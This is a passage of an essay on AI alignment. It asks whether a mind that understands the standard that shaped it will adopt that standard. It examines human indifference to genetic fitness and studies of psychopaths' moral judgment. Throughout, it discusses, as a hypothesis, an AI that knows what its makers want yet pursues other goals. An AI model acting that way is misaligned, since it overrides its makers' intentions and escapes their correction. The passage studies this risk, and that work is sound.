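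Learning the rest of the theory doesn't change what people want. A good explanation is Hume's point that new facts end only those desires that rest on a mistake. People don't want sex, sugar or the company of their friends because they believe these things will spread their genes. When they learn what selection favoured, they find out why they have those desires, but this doesn't correct any belief the desires depended on. Yudkowsky imagined "Where's the fun in that?" as the typical reaction to the idea of caring about nothing but fitness.

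In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) describe a case in which the relevant knowledge was much simpler than evolutionary theory. People seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life. Among our ancestors, those companions were mostly brothers and sisters, so this discouraged incest. But Tooby and Cosmides report that unrelated children who grew up together in small groups in Israeli kibbutzim also lacked sexual interest in one another later on. They must have known that they weren't siblings, and they could have married and had healthy children, but knowing they were unrelated didn't make them attracted to each other.

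Pinker warned against treating the genes' supposed goals as our own deepest and most hidden motives, a mistake that the phrase "selfish gene" encourages. He thought that a father who loves his daughter simply loves her, and isn't secretly investing in copies of his DNA. Genes that led parents to love their children became common, which explains why he has the feeling but doesn't make spreading those genes his motive.

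### Who understands inclusive fitness?

The first step of the argument fails for most people who have ever used contraception, because they did not know what inclusive fitness was. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but the biologist W. D. Hamilton did not work out how to include relatives in the measure of fitness until 1964. A couple who used condoms in 1930 were therefore not disregarding a goal they understood. Symons points out that people consciously choose to have far fewer children than they could, and that they know this because they see similar couples with very large families. But a woman can know that she could have eight children without knowing that selection tends to favour women who do.

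This leaves far fewer useful examples, but still plenty. Anyone who has taken a decent course in evolutionary biology can explain what selection favours and predict what would serve it in circumstances none of their ancestors faced, as the sperm bank calculation shows. That ability is enough to count as understanding in the sense relevant here.

*Why evolutionary psychologists have fewer offspring* (2020), a post on a personal blog, complains that Pinker and other researchers in his field are childless. The blogger admires the field but finds this alarming, on the grounds that evolution surely could not program anyone to give up reproducing voluntarily. If people are adaptation-executers, no such programming is needed, because evolutionary psychologists have the same drives as everyone else and live in a society that offers many ways to satisfy them without having children. A blogger's list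 of names can't show how common childlessness is among them. But Pinker, who wrote the essay explaining why nobody should expect him to pursue fitness, is enough to show that a person can understand what evolution selects for without adopting it as a goal.

Comparing the family sizes of evolutionary biologists and chemists could help show whether understanding evolutionary theory makes a difference on average. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* offers less direct evidence from a study of conscripts. It compares men with their brothers, which removes many differences in upbringing. The men with the highest scores for cognitive ability had only 0.14 more children than men with an IQ of 100, while those with the lowest scores had 0.58 fewer. If understanding what selection favours made people pursue it, one might expect the men best able to understand it to have noticeably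 more children. An extra 0.14 of a child adds 0.07 to the count of gene copies, which is tiny compared with what these men could have gained by donating sperm.

A high test score isn't the same as knowing biology, and even this small difference may have nothing to do with understanding. Hopcroft (2022) reports that in several rich countries, including Sweden, men with higher incomes have more biological children than other men, while women with higher incomes have fewer than other women. Well-paid women presumably understand evolution about as well as well-paid men do, so understanding is unlikely to explain why the pattern is reversed for women.

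### Could a small family be a good strategy?

There is a more serious argument that people pursue fitness. A couple who stop at two children might give each of them a better education and more money, and so end up with more great-grandchildren than a couple who had six. Contraception would then be a way to spread genes, and people who used it might have adopted the goal after all, even if they never thought of it that way.

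Birth rates have generally fallen as countries have grown richer and better able to support large families. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022) calls this an evolutionary paradox that researchers have not resolved. Several had built theoretical models in which having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run, but they lacked data covering enough generations to test the models.

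*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used such data. It studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. By then some of the group had great-great-grandchildren.

To compare families at different stages, they gave each person a score for long-term fitness. They estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied that number by the share of the original person's genes that the descendant carried (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and 0.125 for a great-grandchild) and added up the results.

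The score rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children, and showed no sign of levelling off even among people with the most children. This was true of people from both richer and poorer homes. If small families were a good long-term strategy, the score should have peaked at some moderate number of children. The members of the group had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

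People who grew up with few siblings got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more than people from large families, and some of these benefits reached their grandchildren. The gains were greatest in families that were already well off. But the gains didn't lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues concluded that what helps a family's social position in modern societies conflicts with what spreads its genes.

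This fits an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. In the past, wealth and status reliably helped people's children survive and have children of their own, so selection favoured parents who pursued both and limited the size of their families accordingly. Their descendants still do this in countries where nearly every child survives anyway and hardly anyone is too poor to have children. The economist Theodore Bergstrom reports a similar view, that people have come to value children as one consumer good among many.

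The Swedish scores cover direct descendants only. Someone with no children could make up the difference by helping relatives, as people sometimes suggest of celibate priests with many nieces and nephews. But to match a couple's two children, a priest would have to be responsible for four nieces and nephews who would not otherwise have lived, and to match the average Cryos donor he would need fifty. Pinker found such explanations strained. The study also covers only one part of one country with a generous welfare state. It did not assign family sizes at random, so healthier or more sociable people may have had both more children and more fertile descendants. Even so, the distortion would have to be very large to account for the difference between a steadily rising line and one that peaks at two.

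The Swedes are poor examples of people who understood the goal, however. The youngest of them turned 35 in 1964, the year Hamilton published his theory, and most of those who became parents had already started their families by then. The study shows that limiting a family reduces fitness, but it doesn't show what people do once they know that. The Swedes' children, many of whom became parents after 1964, had 1.8 children each on average, so if Hamilton's ideas reached any of them, they had little effect on the average.

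### People with very many children

A few people do have very many children. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* cites English records of 500 anonymous donors who had each fathered at least ten children, 6,111 in all. One private donor estimated in 2015 that he had about 136. The scientist Bertold Wiesner is thought to have fathered between 300 and 600 children through a British fertility clinic, apparently using his own sperm. Pinker allowed for such cases when he wrote that nobody really strives to spread their genes except a fertility doctor who had inseminated patients with his own semen, the men who gave to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners, and "other weirdos".

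Having many children doesn't prove that someone wanted them, though. A sperm bank told one donor in Texas that five children would be a safe estimate. The head of an American registry that connects donors with their children said she had met men who were shocked to learn they had more than 200. Those men scored over 100 on the count of gene copies, about as high as anyone could hope for, yet most of them had probably wanted some money or to help a couple who couldn't conceive.

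*Deprecated*, a post whose author has since marked it as out of date, claims that a minority of people do pursue inclusive fitness and approach every major decision by asking how to have the most and the best offspring. That may be right, and the argument can allow for such people. But in the discussion *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF* (inclusive genetic fitness), one commenter argues that true maximisers would have used modern reproductive medicine as soon as it appeared and aimed for hundreds of thousands of children each. By that standard, someone who plans carefully for a family of nine probably wants a big family rather than maximum genetic fitness.

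### Would you accept a replacement?

Soares proposed testing whether someone cares about fitness itself by offering them more of it if they give up other things. Suppose a visitor observes that your enjoyment of beautiful scenery is an inefficient way to spread your genes, and offers to replace it with something that does the job better. Your ancestors' pleasure in a green valley with a river may have led them to settle where there was food and safety. The replacement would find such places by calculation, with fewer mistakes. You might worry that the change would make you dull company and that you would have more trouble finding a partner, so the visitor also promises to make you more attractive, by exactly enough to offset this.

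A person who had adopted fitness as their only goal would accept at once. Soares would refuse, and he expected his readers to refuse too. He asked them to notice their thoughts as they looked for reasons. Most would be defending something they enjoy rather than working out the effect on their number of grandchildren.

In his harsher version, you die now, and a machine made from your atoms spends its existence spreading your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. Most people would find this offer horrifying, though it may do more for their inclusive fitness than any other they will ever get.

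One might object that they are only afraid of dying, which tells us little about what they think of their genes. Soares anticipated a similar objection and said that he would gladly die if the machine pursued what he himself would want on careful reflection. But he added that he would expect such a machine to bring him back before long, which weakens his reply. The offer about scenery is a better test because it doesn't involve anyone's death.

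Refusing either offer shows that fitness isn't a person's overriding goal, but they may still give it some weight, because people often care about something without being willing to give up everything else for it. A parent might turn down both offers and still want their family line to continue.

Soares also asked parents to suppose that their children could move their minds into computers and leave their bodies, and therefore their genomes, behind. Would that destroy nearly everything they value about their children? Many parents would be anxious about the procedure, but if it worked they would go on loving their children as before. Parents who answer this way want the children themselves, even though the children would no longer carry any of their genes. This weighs against the argument that wanting children is already a partial adoption of what selection favours.

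## Objections to the evolution case

Critics of the contraception example mostly accept the facts about sperm banks and small families. Some deny that these facts show people failing to adopt a goal, either because they think there was never a goal to adopt or because they think people adopted it well enough. Others grant that people ignore inclusive fitness, but doubt that this tells us much about a machine whose makers can explain what they want.

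### Is fitness a target?

Kaj Sotala objects to the argument's opening premise, that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. He starts with 100 moths whose colour depends mainly on one gene, which has a pale variant and a dark variant. Of these moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds every moth with two pale copies, three quarters of the mixed ones, and half of those with two dark copies, which happen to look pale enough. If each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene, the two variants do as follows:

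- Pale: 120 copies become 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45
- Dark: 80 copies become 2,600, so its fitness is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

The two fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. It would be odd to say he was aiming at high fitness, because whichever colour he favoured would have had the higher figure. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting instead of a breeder. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports him. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

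Sotala adds that selection doesn't keep favouring the same things. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot blackened some of the cities. Dark moths then became common, and pale ones returned after the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals, along with its antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, the toxin is a waste of energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop making it. The antidote then becomes a waste too, and when no bacteria have it, the toxin is an advantage again.

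Selection can even lower a species' average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. But once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and put resources into wood that used to go into fruit. Sotala concludes that humans had no single target to miss. Selection favoured many particular things, such as caring for one's children, and people still pursue most of them.

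A commenter called leogao replied that moth colours in the wild are not picked arbitrarily. A breeder can choose a colour on a whim and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce. In the wild, the soot came first, and dark moths spread because they survived better. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to what selection optimises than any particular colour is.

But the argument about understanding doesn't depend on who is right about this. It requires only a standard that people can describe, apply to new cases and ignore. A man may know exactly how his bank calculates his credit score and what would raise it, without caring what the score is. This is true whether the score is a target or a measurement. Similarly, a biologist can work out that donating sperm would raise his fitness even if fitness only measures how strongly selection acts.

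The evolution case might seem trivial, because people ignore countless standards, such as the number of vowels in their sentences. Evolutionary fitness is more interesting because it helps explain why people have the drives they do. One might expect people who learn this to feel some pull towards fitness, but many feel none.

Sotala himself accepted a modest version of the argument in his exchange with leogao. He agreed that a drive, once created, keeps operating even where its consequences no longer match what it did for our ancestors. He objected to a stronger claim he found in other people's writing, that the human record gives us reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart catastrophically far from its training goal. The argument works as an existence proof even if that stronger claim is false.

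### People who want children

The more popular objection is that people have partly adopted the goal, because most want children. Sotala points out that a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because babies die without years of care. Our ancestors must also have wanted to keep their children alive. They could also limit their families long before modern contraception. Citing a book on the anthropology of childhood, he reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births recorded in one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia ended in infanticide.

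Foragers tend to want few children because they have to carry the small ones from camp to camp, while farmers tend to want more because they can put them to work. Sotala thinks people have always weighed having children against other things, and still do. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted children. The other 78% had children or wanted them, though some of the parents may not have planned to have any.

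Fertility treatment is perhaps the best evidence for this side. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observes that many people who could enjoy sex without children go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to have a child. IVF does the reverse of contraception by providing children without sex, and people pay a lot for it. Contraception can also help people who want children by letting them wait until they can look after a child.

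Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and calls humans a triumph of alignment. He estimates that our species has been more than 10,000 times as successful at copying its genes as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence usually led creatures to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of intelligent species that died out, and nobody has found any. He also thinks some people have consciously pursued something like fitness, and cites the old nobility's concern with bloodlines as an example.

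The size of the human population is poor evidence about anyone's motives. A commenter on Cannell's post suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that cattle then come out ahead of humans, because people breed them for food. Cattle didn't achieve this by adopting a goal. Cannell later debated the question with TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* and accepted that individual humans don't generally optimise for fitness in their own minds. He called this "true but uninteresting", because evolution never makes every individual succeed. That may be a fair view of how well a species has done, but whether understanding a goal leads to adopting it is a question about individuals, because only individuals can understand a goal.

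The wish for children is harder to dismiss, because individuals do have it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The patient becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for much longer, with the same personality and no harmful side effects. They expect that many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and that almost everyone would eventually accept it if it proved safe and cheap. Yet a treated child would carry none of the parents' genes. If each child counts as a half, the total for parents of two would drop from 1 to 0 once both children were treated.

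This example improves on Soares's question about children who move into computers, because a treated child still has a body and lives with the family. The example is still a guess about a technology that doesn't exist, but men who agree to raise a child conceived with donor sperm already accept something similar. Such a man may spend twenty years raising a child who carries none of his genes, and most people would think it strange to tell him that he had missed the point of having a family.

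Many couples choose IVF because they want a child who is biologically theirs, and some would be unhappy to learn that the clinic had used someone else's eggs. They seem to care somewhat about genetic descent, even if they would happily love an adopted child. The supplement allows that a few people may really care about spreading their genes. It also suggests that some who appear to care are competing with other people, and would compete over children without DNA if those became normal.

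Few men try to donate sperm, so whatever weight most people give to passing on their genes must be small. According to the supplement, most tyrants didn't even try to use their power to have thousands of children.

People wanted children for thousands of years before anybody understood inclusive fitness, and learning about it does not usually make them decide to have many more. If the wish for children counts as partial adoption of that goal, it came from selection acting on our ancestors, not from understanding the theory. The wish therefore does not support the hopeful argument that understanding a goal leads one to adopt it.

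The objection does rule out some examples. A devoted parent who wants a large family isn't a clear case of someone who gives the goal no weight. A childless biologist who doesn't want children and doesn't try to help relatives have more is a much better example.

### Did the understanding come too late?

Selection can strengthen a tendency only if some individuals already have it. Our distant ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they had no desire for it that selection could strengthen. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a post about training AI systems with human feedback, describes the genome as having no knob for valuing genetic fitness that evolution could turn up. An AI that already has a concept of kindness might contain something like such a knob.

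The only reason people don't care about fitness may be that humans discovered the concept after their desires had evolved. This objection is strong because it explains the human result without assuming that understanding a goal generally has no effect on what people want.

One commenter on the post replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare with their neighbours. The number of grandchildren is a very good guide to fitness, and counting them required no biology. If selection required only that people have the concept, they should have evolved to plan their lives around having as many grandchildren as possible. The commenter felt slightly better imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse imagining a hundred, and said that a liking for books affected an ordinary day far more.

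The commenter suggested several reasons why selection had not produced such a wish. Working out how each friendship might affect the number of one's grandchildren takes a lot of thought, early humans may not have been able to plan that far ahead, and genes influence a person's goals only very indirectly. The post's author thought people might have evolved some desire for surviving grandchildren, but conceded that the evidence did not favour the theory about missing concepts over other explanations.

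*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* looks more closely at that indirect route. Genes help to build a brain before it has learned anything, and they can't specify in advance where it will store a particular idea. They can build a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, because the nerves from the eye are in a predictable place. But the brains of people born blind develop very differently from those of sighted people, so a circuit built to detect the idea of a person where sighted people store it would miss it in someone born blind. The post gives only about a 3% chance that genes directly reach several interesting kinds of thought.

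A critic replied that genes can influence thinking in another way. Older parts of the brain produce fear, for example, and newer parts learn to predict it, so that just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon triggers the bodily response. The author agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the same mechanism works for abstract concepts, which nobody in the exchange supplied.

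If genes can't easily reach learned ideas, the commenter's point about grandchildren is much weaker. Our ancestors could have had the concept for a million years without selection being able to make them strongly desire it. The timing objection also needs restating, because even if people had known Hamilton's theory in the Stone Age, it might still have been hard for selection to make them want what it described. Either way, we can't learn from human evolution what would happen if a training process could act directly on a concept the learner already had.

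The objection limits the example, but the human case still counts against the hope that late understanding will repair goals that have already formed. A student who first hears of inclusive fitness at eighteen already has friends, appetites and ambitions, and learning about it doesn't replace them. Bensinger's seed would be in much the same position, and so would Loosemore's machine if it were already pursuing smiling faces or dopamine drips when its programmers began to protest. The human case offers little guidance about a learner that has the concept while its motives are still forming, as a language model may after pretraining.

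### Evolution never asked

Natural selection has no wishes, so people who use contraception aren't disobeying it. TekhneMakre accepted this during the debate with Cannell and stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense. TekhneMakre instead proposed calling people "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another. An agent is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it tramples its maker's goals. An AI could be misaligned in both ways, but humans can't be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution isn't an agent.

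A good objection to the evolution case is that people may ignore genetic fitness because nobody wants them to pursue it, whereas an AI would know that its makers cared about the result. Its makers could also explain their reasons and object when it went wrong. A request from a person may give an AI a reason to comply that a fact about genes could never give us.

A story by Steven Byrnes helps to test this. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI training and offers the story in its place. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises it, an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's initial conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. We can extend the story by having Ev return and announce that the purpose all along was to make as many copies of our genes as possible. A childless biologist who already knew what selection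 favours would then also know that somebody wants it.

Whether that fact moves her depends on what else she cares about. She may be grateful to Ev for her existence, or afraid of what Ev will do if she refuses. She may think that creatures owe something to their makers. If none of this is true, she is like the chess player who knows her opponent wants to exchange queens. She fully understands Ev's wish, but it doesn't make her want to have a baby.

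Some religious believers have large families because they take "be fruitful and multiply" as an instruction from God, and it matters to them that someone gave it. For them, a creator's wish provides a reason to have children that natural selection can't. But they already love or fear God, or believe that they ought to obey him. An atheist can know the same verse and still choose to have only two children. A designer's wish can therefore motivate a creature that already cares about the designer, but learning of the wish doesn't by itself make the creature care.

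A moral rationalist could answer that the biologist ought to do as Ev asks, whatever she feels. That would require an argument that makers are entitled to obedience, and few people would accept one that obliged her to spend her life producing children for Ev. Some requests from makers, such as a request not to hurt anybody, may deserve much more respect, but hurting people would be wrong even if the makers had never asked.

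Designers' more practical advantage over natural selection is that they can look ahead. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which intelligent breeders choose traits they want, such as docility and obedience. It argues that we therefore can't assume AI systems will acquire the selfish drives typical of wild animals. This is a reasonable ground for optimism, but it doesn't depend on the animal understanding what the breeder wants. A sheepdog, for example, can be fully obedient without knowing why the shepherd wants the flock moved.

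The contraception case can't show how a mind would respond to a maker who asked something of it, because nobody asked anything of us. It does show that some people understand what selection favoured in their ancestors, know how to serve it with little effort, and don't value it for its own sake. This refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent creature will adopt the standard that shaped it once it learns what that standard was.

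## What psychopaths understand about right and wrong

Psychopaths are said to understand morality without caring about it. If that is true, they are a closer match than contraception users for an AI that knows what its makers want and doesn't care, because parents, teachers and courts ask everyone to behave morally and usually explain why, while nobody asked people to spread their genes. Psychologists can test whether psychopaths understand morality, and have been trying to since at least 1951.

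### The checklist

Psychopathy is a disputed diagnosis based on callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. Researchers disagree about whether it is a single condition or a set of traits that everyone has to some degree. The British physician James Prichard wrote of "moral insanity" in the 1830s, and in his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described the lack of a moral sense as a hallmark of the condition.

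The usual measure of psychopathy in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. A rater interviews a prisoner for 60 to 90 minutes, reads his file, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. Some items concern his personality and feelings, such as glib charm, shallow emotions and lack of remorse. Others concern how he has lived, such as impulsiveness, trouble in childhood and living off other people. The usual cut-off for calling someone a psychopath is 30, though some European researchers use 26.

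A man could score zero on five of the items, including lack of remorse, and still reach 30, so two prisoners with the same diagnosis may have quite different minds. Studies of students and the general public mostly use questionnaires in which people rate themselves. A student whose score is high for her university may have little in common with a prisoner who scores 30, so research on "psychopathic traits" in students is only indirect evidence about psychopaths.

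### Rules that a teacher can't waive

Children as young as three can tell moral rules from conventional ones. They say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. Psychologists turned this distinction into a test called the moral/conventional task, in which a researcher describes misdeeds and asks whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. Most adults think permission would excuse wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, but not hitting someone there.

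The task seems like a good way to find out whether someone understands morality or has only memorised a list of prohibitions. Someone who knew only that wearing pyjamas and hitting were both forbidden couldn't tell which would be acceptable with permission.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to psychopathic offenders, whom *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes as psychiatric hospital patients with a legal classification of Psychopathic Disorder. They had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart, which Blair attributed to a lack of empathy. On his account, most people come to see that hurting someone is wrong, whatever the rules say, because other people's distress upsets them. Without that reaction, a psychopath would regard hitting a waiter as just another breach of the rules.

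But someone who thought that way should have said that both acts become acceptable once the rules allow them. Neil Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that Blair's patients tended to do the opposite, insisting that even the trivial acts would be wrong no matter who allowed them. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed to improve their chances of release. If so, they didn't fully understand how law-abiding people think, because law-abiding people don't object to pyjamas in a restaurant if the owner allows them.

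There are other reasons to be wary of Blair's result. His sample was small, and *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) notes that the stories were written for children. It also notes that young psychopaths tend to make the opposite error from adults, treating most misdeeds as permissible, which is hard to explain if a single emotional deficit causes both errors. The task itself is an imperfect test of morality. Levy observes that boxers can waive their right not to be punched, and that parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour may well be worse than pinching someone.

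Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick them out. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded only that there wasn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

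Levy thought the new version was too easy, because knowing that half the acts belong in each group helps people classify the doubtful ones. He reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and that offenders with high scores on the emotional part of the PCL-R did somewhat worse. The second result is a reason not to rely too heavily on total scores. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different parts of the PCL-R were linked to opposite tendencies in moral decisions, which can cancel out when researchers look only at the total.

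Levy's main complaint was that the offenders had to say what most people would consider wrong, not what they themselves considered wrong. He was asking whether psychopaths deserve blame, which depends a great deal on whether they accept those moral judgments. For the argument about AI, asking about most people's views makes the test more useful, because understanding a goal doesn't require accepting it. An offender who can predict other people's moral verdicts understands at least part of what morality requires, even if he thinks the verdicts are nonsense.

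### Fourteen offenders and 21 dilemmas

People most often cite the study by Cima and colleagues for the claim about psychopaths, partly because its title is a neat summary of the claim. They recruited 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a forensic psychiatric centre in the Netherlands, and 35 healthy men with no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a greater benefit.

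Seven of the dilemmas involved impersonal harm. In a typical one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The other 14 were personal, meaning you would have to inflict the harm directly, for instance by pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. After each dilemma, the men answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you X?"

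All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal dilemmas than to the personal ones, and they did not differ significantly in how often they said yes overall. If the groups had really been the same, chance alone would have produced differences at least as large as these about 81% of the time. In case the psychopaths were lying about the dilemmas, Cima and colleagues also asked directly how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, not to steal, and so on. The psychopaths averaged 276 on this questionnaire, the other offenders 290 and the healthy men 286, and these differences weren't significant either.

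The psychopaths did differ emotionally from the other two groups. In a separate test designed to cause stress, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other groups but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that normal emotions aren't necessary for this kind of moral judgment, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

Their data can't support so confident a conclusion. Failing to find a difference is good evidence of sameness only when a study would probably have found a difference if there were one. With 14 psychopaths and 35 healthy men, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations. A difference that large would put about four in five psychopaths above the average healthy man. The study could easily have missed anything much smaller. (Cima and colleagues also ran a Bayesian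 analysis designed to test whether the groups were the same, but no analysis can extract much precision from 14 people.)

Eleven of the personal dilemmas involved harming one person to benefit others, and the psychopaths said yes more often than the healthy men on eight of them. On four, they exceeded the other groups by 20 to 40 percentage points. In a group of 14, one man's answer changes the result by seven points, so these differences may well be chance, but the answers hardly show that the groups think alike. The psychopaths' average PCL-R score was about 27, below the cut-off of 30 that many American studies use.

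The wording of the question is at least as serious a problem. Participants were asked whether they would push the man, not whether pushing him is permissible, and someone may think it would be wrong and still say he would do it. The results therefore measure predicted behaviour, although the paper discusses them as judgments about what is permissible.

The wording makes the result harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If psychopaths know that pushing a man to his death is wrong and don't care, we would expect them to answer differently from other people when asked what they would do. Perhaps they gave the answers they thought a decent person would give, since patients in a secure hospital have good reason to do that. They would then have needed to know what those answers were, which would support the claim that they understand morality. But nobody can tell from their answers whether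 they did this.

### Judging an act and choosing it

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked participants whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it, using the same dilemmas for both questions. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and you can use the ventilation system to divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is asleep. Half of the participants answered the question about acceptability first, and the other half answered the question about action first.

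People who rated themselves higher on psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. Ten more points on the part of the questionnaire about emotional traits, such as callousness, raised the odds of saying "I would" by about half, while scores on the rest of the questionnaire made no significant difference.

One would expect this pattern if psychopathic traits affect what people are willing to do but not their moral judgment. But the participants were 102 French students, 91 of them women, and the link between their total trait scores and their choices was barely significant (p = 0.048). Finding a significant effect on one question but not on the other is also weaker evidence than showing that the two effects differ, since the first may be only slightly larger than the second.

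Tassy and colleagues hoped the distinction would explain why earlier studies disagreed. They thought psychopaths had given normal answers in Cima and colleagues' study because the question was whether an act was moral. But Cima and colleagues asked "Would you X?", so the explanation doesn't work for that study. Small samples are a more likely reason for the disagreement.

### What 4,376 people add

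To address the problem of small samples, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They looked at two types of test. One was the sacrificial dilemma, in which people choose whether to harm one person for the sake of several. The other was based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In a test of this type, participants might decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Their score depends on which reasons they find important, from immature ones such as avoiding punishment to advanced ones such as protecting human rights.

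Psychopathy had a correlation of .16 with unusual answers to the dilemmas, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. Its correlation with less advanced reasoning was .10, which accounts for 1% of the variation and was not statistically significant when Marshall and colleagues tested it separately (p = .11). They concluded that there was at best modest support for the common belief that psychopaths fail to understand moral principles.

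Even these small figures may be too high, because the average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Marshall and colleagues mention one early study in which psychopaths reasoned at a higher level than other people on Kohlberg's scale.

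It is also doubtful that the .16 measures poor understanding. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a deficit, but many philosophers would defend that choice. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think people high in psychopathy are more likely to choose the sacrifice because they mind causing harm less than because they care more about saving lives. That would be a difference in motivation, and they could have it while knowing perfectly well how other people judge such sacrifices.

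The weakness of the meta-analysis is that few of its participants were psychopaths. Most were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires. Only two of the 17 samples that answered dilemmas had PCL-R scores, the Dutch sample and a sample of American prisoners from *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2011). Among those prisoners, psychopaths were more willing than others to accept impersonal harms, and psychopaths with low anxiety were also more willing to accept personal ones. The correlation for the two samples together was .19, but with so few people the true correlation could easily be zero or twice as large.

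Marshall and colleagues separately analysed a third type of test, which asks people what matters to them when they judge an act, such as whether someone was harmed or whether someone showed disrespect for authority. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to be less concerned about harm (a correlation of −.26) and fairness (−.17). In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) found that the more psychopathic of 222 male offenders also gave less support to both. Giving weight to a consideration is closer to adopting a goal than to understanding it. The correlation with concern about harm is stronger than those with the dilemmas or with moral reasoning, which is suggestive, but the tests are too different for a precise comparison.

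### The sugar and the poison

In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 45 men in a Wisconsin prison to read 48 short stories and rate what someone did in each, from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). Twenty of the men had scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, and the other 25 had scored 20 or less.

In one story, Grace is touring a chemical plant and puts white powder in her friend's coffee. In some versions the powder is sugar and in others it is poison. Grace also believes, depending on the version, either that it is sugar or that it is poison. This gives four combinations of what she intends and what happens, and each man read one of them. The other stories followed the same scheme. The average ratings were:

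| | Psychopaths | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Failed attempt to harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Harmless act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The psychopaths and the other men rated deliberate harm almost identically, which is better evidence that the two groups judge alike than anything in the Dutch study. Although the groups were small, the men within each group agreed closely, so the true difference is probably no more than about a third of a point. The question was easy, since hardly anyone approves of poisoning a friend. The ratings for failed attempts are more impressive, because to condemn Grace when her friend is unharmed, a man has to work out what she believed and intended. The psychopaths did this as readily as the others.

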